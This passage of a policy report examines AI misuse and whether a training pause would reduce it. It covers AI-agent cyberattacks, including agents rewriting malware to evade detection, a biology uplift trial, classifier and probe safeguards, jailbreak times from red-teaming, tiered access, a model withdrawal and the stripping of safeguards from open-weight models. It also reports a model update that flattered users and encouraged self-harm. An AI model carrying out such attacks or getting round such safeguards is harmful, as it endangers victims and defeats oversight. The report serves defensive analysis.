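- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Another breach took only hours from first access to bulk theft.
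- An espionage group, which Anthropic links to the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. When security products detected its malware, AI agents rewrote it.
- Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. They also had AI search network equipment for unknown security flaws, and in one month it found more than a dozen possible ones, a small part of a much wider surge in such discoveries.

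Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm attackers do with AI than without it, and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. The concept is close to marginal risk. The company believes campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier.

That claim is more convincing for some cases than others. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters were doing serious damage before they had capable AI, so AI probably added speed and volume to operations they could have run anyway. The lone activist's case is better evidence, since one person without AI has far fewer ways to run a campaign against many organisations. But nobody ran the same attacks without AI for comparison, and the estimate of what would have happened is Anthropic's own. The company also chose these cases because they were the most notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks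 are. Its incentives are mixed, because threat reports draw attention both to the dangers of its product and to the quality of its investigators. Ortutay notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when this report came out.

The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, but their stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers, or the company may have missed some misuse. Either way, the attackers in its report did a lot of damage without the best model then available.

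Attackers do still want better models. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. None of those ways worked, but the effort suggests that at least one attacker expected the next model to be much more valuable than the current one.

The gap between the best models and ordinary ones also closes quickly. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers, but sells Opus 5.5 more widely, with filters set to block more than usual. Without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than any other model in the comparison, so preventing misuse depends heavily on those filters.

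Barry estimates that open-weight models lag hosted models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. At that lag, the best open-weight models of December 2026 would be about as capable in this area as hosted models from May or June, when some of the attackers in Anthropic's report were still active. An attacker who lost access to Claude could probably get similar help from a downloaded model now.

Some test results point the other way, but they are older. Liu and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models quickly solved easy and medium security puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Attackers have found ways around these weaknesses. In Anthropic's cases, a person usually chose the targets and stepped in when necessary, while agent software kept long campaigns on track. Agents that attack systems without being told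 to are a different problem, because the user is not the attacker.

A pause would deny attackers the next model, which seems to have some value to them. They could still improve their agent software or move to open-weight models as these catch up.

### Misuse that providers do not see

Each provider sees only the misuse of its own service, so it misses what people do with downloaded models. Liu and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that open-weight models handled about a third of its text by late 2025. Those figures exclude use on private machines.

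Offenders also hide on hosted services by using other people's accounts. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid account. To the provider, the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. ShinyHunters affiliates also used keys they found during their break-ins, so their victims paid for the AI used in later attacks.

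Providers' counts of misuse are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total. They could also become less informative during a pause. If open-weight models caught up with hosted ones, more offenders would have a reason to leave monitored services, and a provider might report falling misuse while total misuse rose.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Helping people make biological or chemical weapons is potentially the most harmful kind of misuse, but it is also the kind with the least evidence of actual harm. Ortutay describes a case from Anthropic's report in which somebody asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. The research aimed to make the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. Scientists sometimes propose such work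 for legitimate reasons, so the request is worrying but doesn't show that anyone was trying to make a weapon.

Much better evidence on marginal risk comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI helped beginners do real laboratory work. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen out dangerous requests, so these can't explain the result.

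Over eight weeks the participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

1. measuring small volumes of liquid accurately;
2. growing human cells;
3. assembling pieces of DNA;
4. producing a virus, in this case a harmless type common in gene therapy;
5. measuring an amount of RNA.

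Staff set the goals and gave safety training, but no instructions on how to do the tasks. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was how many people completed the second, third and fourth tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

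The range is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so the result doesn't show that AI gave no help.

The secondary results suggest that AI gave some help. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), but this was one of several comparisons, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke tasks two to five into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher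 completion rate on 21 of them.

They also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than a planned test would give, because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Still, it suggests that AI from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists.

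The participants' experience helps explain why. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a written description. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

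### Why the trial does not settle the question for late 2026

Participants spent most of their time with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology software makes far fewer errors with sequences and protocols, which were among the obstacles participants faced. (Specialised biological models are a separate issue.) Users also get better at working with AI. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use it, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

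In other respects the trial was easier than real life. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and let people practise each step separately. Someone with bad intentions would have to obtain the equipment, combine the steps and avoid attention. Because the trial tested beginners, it is little guide to how much AI would help a trained team with money.

Anthropic's tests deal more with skilled users. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, the company describes two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

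Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it called the CB-2 decision much less clear than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

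For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic again concluded that CB-2 was out of reach. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Participants, including experts, used the model on two demanding research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Sixteen people worked on each problem, and 13 and 14 of them respectively said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reading the literature and analysing data, but it cited papers with little relevance and mistook small variations for new ideas.

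These figures are a rough estimate of marginal risk among skilled people. If a working day is eight hours, the model saved them almost seven-eighths of the time. But the estimate relies on the judgement of graders and participants, has no comparison group, and covers only written plans. Hong and colleagues measured laboratory work, at which most of their participants failed. The CB-1 judgement and the trial are therefore compatible, because a newer model can be a real help to someone with some training even though an older one did not enable complete beginners to finish.

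Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2. But he is not convinced that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened, and he wants Anthropic to specify what score would count as crossing the line. That request is reasonable, since the company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides the outcome. Repeating the laboratory trial with late-2026 models and some trained biologists among the participants would probably be more useful than another round of written plans.

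A pause could help more here than with any other kind of misuse. If existing general models are below CB-2, stopping larger training runs could delay the first model that crosses it. The delay would be less reliable if better tools or further fine-tuning could bring existing models up to that threshold. A pause also wouldn't prevent models from helping with known weapons, a risk for which Anthropic already relies on safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable, which anyone can use, has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

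### The misuse types compared

The last column compares the next frontier model with the AI already in use, because that is the difference a training pause would make.

| Misuse | Least capable system needed | Strength of evidence for added harm | Would a training pause reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images without consent, child abuse imagery | Image generator on a home computer | Strong that harm occurs, since the image is itself the harm; weaker on how much AI adds in total | Hardly at all |
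| Voice and video fraud | Voice or video cloning tool, with a language model for the script | Moderate: real cases, but AI's share of losses is hard to isolate | Very little |
| Influence campaigns | Small language model | Weak: clear evidence of use, little of any effect on audiences | A little, if better planning makes campaigns more effective |
| Cyberattacks | Good coding model with agent software | Fairly strong: real victims and fast attacks, but no comparison group | Partly; attackers would keep existing models and could improve their agent software |
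| Help with known biological or chemical weapons | Uncertain; Anthropic treats its current leading models as capable enough | Weak: no significant effect on beginners in mid-2025, and possible help to people with some training since | Partly, though existing models would still need safeguards |
| Help with new biological or chemical weapons | Probably a more capable model than any Anthropic has released | Weak: based on written plans and expert judgement | Probably, for as long as other improvements do not close the gap |

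## What can companies do about the models they host?

The provider of a hosted model has several chances to stop a dangerous request. Suppose a customer asks a model to find a security flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. That customer might be a company testing its own software or a criminal. The provider can check who the customer is, train the model to refuse, screen the request and the answer with separate software, look for patterns across conversations, close the account, and warn other companies or the police. Any of these measures can fail, so providers combine them.

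### Checking the customer

Providers often know little about an ordinary customer beyond an email address and a payment method. They ask for more when a customer wants fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains how the company vets people who defend computer systems. From June 2026, OpenAI also required individuals using its most permissive cybersecurity models to turn on stronger account security. Organisations could instead confirm that their sign-in systems resist phishing.

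Measures like these make accounts harder to steal, which matters because the activist in Anthropic's threat report worked for a month using stolen API keys. They are less effective against people who open accounts in bulk. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people who copy its models through distillation often use thousands of fake accounts. Verifying a customer's name also reveals little about their intentions, since a security consultant with valid papers can still attack a former employer.

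### Training the model to refuse

Developers fine-tune models on examples of requests they should decline. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the time of GPT-4, notes that OpenAI cut that model's rule-breaking responses by 82%. OpenAI had spent six months on safety measures, but within 24 hours of release users found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards.

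The wording of a request for an exploit doesn't show whether the customer owns the program. Even a model that nobody has jailbroken may therefore refuse an honest tester or help a criminal.

### Screening requests and answers

A classifier is a smaller AI system that labels text as allowed or forbidden. It runs alongside the main model and can block a request that the model would have answered. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first large system of this kind. The researchers wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One checks the customer's request, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it.

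In a test of 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded when the model relied on its trained refusals alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. But the system also refused 0.38% of real traffic, nearly all of it presumably harmless, and added about 23% to the computation needed to run the model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both costs. Their system works in two stages:

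1. A "linear probe" takes the numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer, and combines them into a score for how harmful the conversation looks. It averages the score over neighbouring pieces of text, so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block.
2. If the score is high, a separate classifier examines the request and answer together. The system blocks the answer if a weighted average of the two scores is too high.

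The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, it needs about 377,000 operations per token (a short piece of text), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token. During a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent 5.5% of requests to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

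| System | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2025 | 0.38% | 23% on top of running the model | Not measured in the same way |
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 0.073% | Baseline | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| 2026 system | 0.05% | 3.5% of the baseline | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

Most of the fall in refusals therefore came before the new design, which did more to reduce cost. If the rebuilt system cost about as much to run as the one published in 2025, the 2026 system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

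The evidence that the newer design is also harder to beat is encouraging but thin. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, counted a weakness as serious if one method got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. They found one, but a result that good would occur by luck about one time in nine even if the newer design were no better. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, which is a method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the paid testing programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

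Those classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A wider filter can interrupt many more people. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. Anthropic said they intervened in less than 5% of sessions. In these cases, the system passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user, rather than simply refusing.

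### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous requests are rare, which limits what a provider can conclude from an alarm. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the filter will probably catch the dangerous one, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Halving the rate of false alarms to 0.05% would still leave about 500.

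That may be acceptable if a flag only means that a weaker model replies. Closing an account or calling the police on the same evidence would be indefensible, since the chance that a flagged request is dangerous is below one in a thousand. That chance is higher if the provider has other grounds for suspicion. In a group of accounts where 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, the same filter would flag about one harmless request for each dangerous one.

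A 95% catch rate is also less protective than it sounds, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after three blocked attempts would reduce that to 14%. But a business whose software sends 1,000 harmless requests a day would set off about one false alarm daily, so the same rule would close its account within days. Providers need to consider what the flagged requests were about and how often they occur relative to the customer's normal use.

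### Reviewing accounts, banning users and warning others

Some attacks are visible only across many conversations. A customer might ask how a program handles passwords on Monday, how to test it on Tuesday and how to hide log entries on Wednesday, and no single request would look serious. To find such patterns, a provider has to keep records. Anthropic requires data from its Mythos-class models (which include Fable) to be kept for 30 days, though it has since added exceptions for some business customers. It says it will not train new models on these records and will log each time an employee views them.

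Review can come too late, since the customer may already have the answer. It also works poorly when an attacker spreads the work over several accounts or providers.

Once a provider is confident that a customer is misusing a model, it can warn the customer, reduce their access or ban them. A ban stops careless offenders but only delays determined ones, who can open another account, buy stolen keys or move to a competitor. Bans are therefore more effective when other companies know about them.

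Companies are still working out how to share information about misuse. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give officials its threat reports before publication. It is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much skill they take to use and how easily others could find them. A shared scale would help companies decide which findings need an urgent warning, but it wouldn't settle when to name a customer to a competitor or the police. Because false alarms are common and a false accusation could do lasting damage, a person should examine the evidence before any such report.

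### How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute has a team that tries to defeat companies' safeguards and tells the companies what it finds. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain malicious requests, up from minutes to several hours. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

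Protection also varies by company and by type of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the institute's red-team lead said that the newest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took about five hours. Companies have concentrated on preventing a few kinds of misuse, and his team could jailbreak models for other kinds of request in about 10 minutes.

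The institute's most recent reported time is about six hours, which its team took in May 2026 to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The following month, in a brief test, the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 but did not complete one. External testers in Anthropic's bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

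Six hours of expert work will deter most casual offenders, but a state or a well-funded criminal group can easily supply it. Real attackers face some obstacles that testers do not. In one test that The Star describes, the team sent a model thousands of automated prompts, and a customer who did that would risk losing the account. An attacker also needs the model to keep answering throughout a long project, while a tester may need only one forbidden answer.

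### Different safeguards for different customers

A provider can relax its safeguards for customers it has vetted. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. Organisations that want Mythos, the version with relaxed safeguards, must apply through a cybersecurity or life sciences programme. The public loses little by using Fable for general work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks.

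OpenAI has a more finely divided system for cybersecurity called Daybreak.

| Access level | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone | Strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Fewer restrictions on cybersecurity or life-science work |
| OpenAI standard | Anyone | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, generally not the newest |
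| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | Access to a newer specialised model |

OpenAI published an example in May, under an earlier version of the programme, that shows how the tiers work. A user asked for code to exploit a publicly known flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 declined. With trusted access, the model wrote the code and tested it locally, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on a local test service. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse fewer requests and had not aimed to make it much more capable.

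Our customer could therefore get help with the exploit after proving a legitimate need. But OpenAI has to trust that the customer owns the system being tested. Its rules forbid approved customers from reselling access or building it into products for others, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from internet addresses that the organisation has registered. These controls make a stolen key less useful, though a dishonest employee at an approved firm could still bypass most of them.

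Companies have disagreed about how widely to share models and tools with strong cybersecurity capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to make its cybersecurity tools more widely available to defenders. Anthropic later extended its programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A small group is easier to vet and monitor, but it excludes most software maintainers. The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that attackers can get similar capabilities from open-weight models within months, and defenders need that time to fix their systems.

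### What the safeguards cost honest users

Reviewing conversations reduces customers' privacy. Hospitals, banks and law firms may not want an AI company to hold their data for 30 days. Anthropic addresses this with a system that keeps the records on the customer's own cloud storage. Software checks them for misuse, and by default the customer's own staff carry out any human review. This protects confidentiality, but it is a weak check on misuse by the customer's own management.

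Blocking has hurt scientists more than most users. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which reduced interruptions by about 85%. People could then get answers about symptoms or laboratory results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists could not rely on Fable. The access programme for life scientists is meant to solve this, but it had only begun to enrol people in September.

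Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that weakened some answers to AI researchers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a researcher who gets a bad answer cannot tell whether the model is incapable or the company has weakened the answer. A visible block is better because the user can appeal or go elsewhere.

Verification also favours people with an employer and the right documents. An individual can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Daybreak Red. A volunteer who maintains software may therefore have weaker tools than a security firm, even if far more people depend on the volunteer's code. People without identity papers, or from countries that a provider doesn't serve, may be unable to apply at all. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it admitted only US organisations. Providers could reduce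 this unfairness by accepting other evidence, such as a public record of fixing security flaws or a reference from an established project.

### Withdrawing a model

If the other defences fail, a provider can switch the model off. The clearest test came on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government ordered the company, under export controls, to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models and kept its other models running.

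The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the order a misunderstanding and said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

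Anthropic has an interest in this account, and the government has not published its technical case. But if the tests are right, the withdrawal did very little to reduce what attackers can do. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on Anthropic's own draft scale for how much it adds to existing tools.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests in routine programming. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

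Nobody has published a measure of the harm to users. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but those people had had it for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. Businesses that had already built Fable 5 into their software had more work to do. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned companies that automatic requests from their own tools and agents could count as exports if foreign staff could use the model through those tools and agents.

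The defenders who used Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software lost access to it for at least two weeks. Partners outside the United States waited longer, because Anthropic was still negotiating their access when Fable returned. The order did not cover the earlier Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered roughly comparable, so defenders who could still use it may have lost little. There is no public evidence that an attack succeeded because of the gap or that the withdrawal prevented one.

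The episode shows that a government can remove a hosted model from worldwide use within hours. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies have relied on for a year would be much more disruptive. A narrower measure would often be enough, such as blocking one kind of request, suspending one group of customers or sending risky questions to a weaker model. Governments can also act before a full release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, so fewer customers would have lost access if something had gone wrong.

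### What a provider could tighten during a pause

Companies could strengthen almost all of these defences without a large training run. Identity checks, record keeping, bans, information sharing and withdrawal plans need staff and rules but hardly any training compute. A provider can also make an existing classifier stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks a request, though this will also block more harmless requests.

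Training a new classifier takes little compute. As a rule of thumb, training needs about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so fine-tuning a 10-billion-parameter classifier on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.6% of what MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone use without approval. Anthropic's two weeks of work in June and its biology update in August both improved safeguards on a model it had already finished. Teaching the main model itself to refuse more reliably would take more compute, especially through reinforcement learning, and a large enough run might need approval.

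A pause would also mean that safeguard teams have to adapt to new models less often. A linear probe depends on one model's internal workings, so each new model needs a new probe and a new round of testing. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. With fewer launches to prepare for, a company could keep such a team working on the models already in use, or it could decide that it no longer needed the team. Regulators could prevent companies from dropping this work by letting them keep selling a model only if they continue to test it.

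Attackers would also benefit from the stability, because they would have longer to study the same models. Providers can fix the jailbreaks they know about, but they may not hear about the ones criminals keep secret. As hosted services become stricter, attackers also have more reason to use downloaded models instead.

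## What can be done about models that anyone can download?

In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide after a government order. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120B, because existing copies would still work even if OpenAI stopped offering the model. People download it from the sharing site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the release of gpt-oss-120B with an update to the hosted model GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found in 2025 that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

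Most defences for hosted models depend on users reaching the model through the provider. Someone who runs their own copy can leave out the classifier that screens requests, and the provider has no account to ban and no record of conversations to review. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the weights, so it comes with the download, but a short round of fine-tuning removes it.

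Many people share models whose safeguards have been removed. A search of Hugging Face described in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 repositories linked to removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held altered models in their original form and 8,164 held compressed copies, so deleting an original would often leave other copies online. Another search found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. These counts don't show how many people use the models or what they use them for.

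Once a model's weights are public, governments and companies can only limit how the model spreads and what people do with it. Before then, the developer can still change the training or decide not to publish. During a pause, developers would still have these options for new models small enough to be legal and for finished models whose weights they have kept private.

### Removing dangerous material before training

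A model can't easily repeat what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text, but for the others they first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In one version, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents from the data for the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

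O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on these subjects, and did about as well on unrelated tests.

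They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

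The filtered models had a different weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the models could use it. Someone could therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search engine or a folder of scientific papers. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passage, but no model withstood the passage and fine-tuning together.

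This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. But a beginner may not know which paper to look for or how to apply it. Casper and colleagues know of no test comparing how well large models search with and without expert knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took 17 hours on two data-center chips. By the usual rule of thumb, it needed about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone use without approval. They think the main obstacle would be finding good training material. The dataset they used and its accompanying test cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset would require scarcer expertise. A trained team might already have such material.

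### Later experiments on filtering

Two studies from 2026 support filtering in principle but suggest that people could undo it more easily than O'Brien and colleagues found. Both used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained smaller models than O'Brien's team did.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole documents reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute about 30-fold. Removing only words and phrases reduced it as much as cutting compute more than 7,000-fold, and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. Restoring medical ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning after word-level removal as after "unlearning",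 which is further training meant to make a finished model lose certain knowledge. After document removal, the method O'Brien and colleagues used, it took only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much medical text a model with about 1 billion parameters then needed to train on to match an unfiltered one.

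| Method | Tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 1 |
| Unlearning after filtering | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Word-level filtering | 230,000 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. This is encouraging because models worth misusing are much larger. But 2 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, and training a 1-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about half a minute on one H100 GPU.

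The 100,000-token figure is hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model could, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge. A model might pick up the style of medical papers before it relearned the facts in them. Until someone runs both tests on the same large model, 300 million is better read as the result of one experiment than as a general safety margin.

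Filtering has also failed in some experiments. Casper and colleagues cite a test by OpenAI's researchers in which it did not work on gpt-oss. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reversed filtering in protein models at relatively low cost. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained only on images labelled safe still produced some unsafe ones, and fine-tuning them on more safe images increased the share of unsafe images they produced.

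Filtering therefore helps against only some kinds of misuse. It works best on specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents, such as how to alter a virus. O'Brien and colleagues found that it did not reliably prevent models from producing toxic language or complying with harmful requests. Filtering would do little about fraud or propaganda, which need fluent writing rather than rare knowledge. Attacking and defending computers require much of the same knowledge, so removing enough material to prevent a model from attacking might also make it poor at defence.

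A pause could hinder both filtering and suppression, because they require training a model from scratch. The 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP each, so under the draft treaty a developer would need approval to repeat the experiment. Retraining a model the size of gpt-oss-120B on filtered data would be illegal without an exception. It would be reasonable to grant an exception to replace a widely used model with a safer model of the same ability. The old model would remain available, though, so the replacement would help only if people had a reason to switch.

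### Training a finished model to resist alteration

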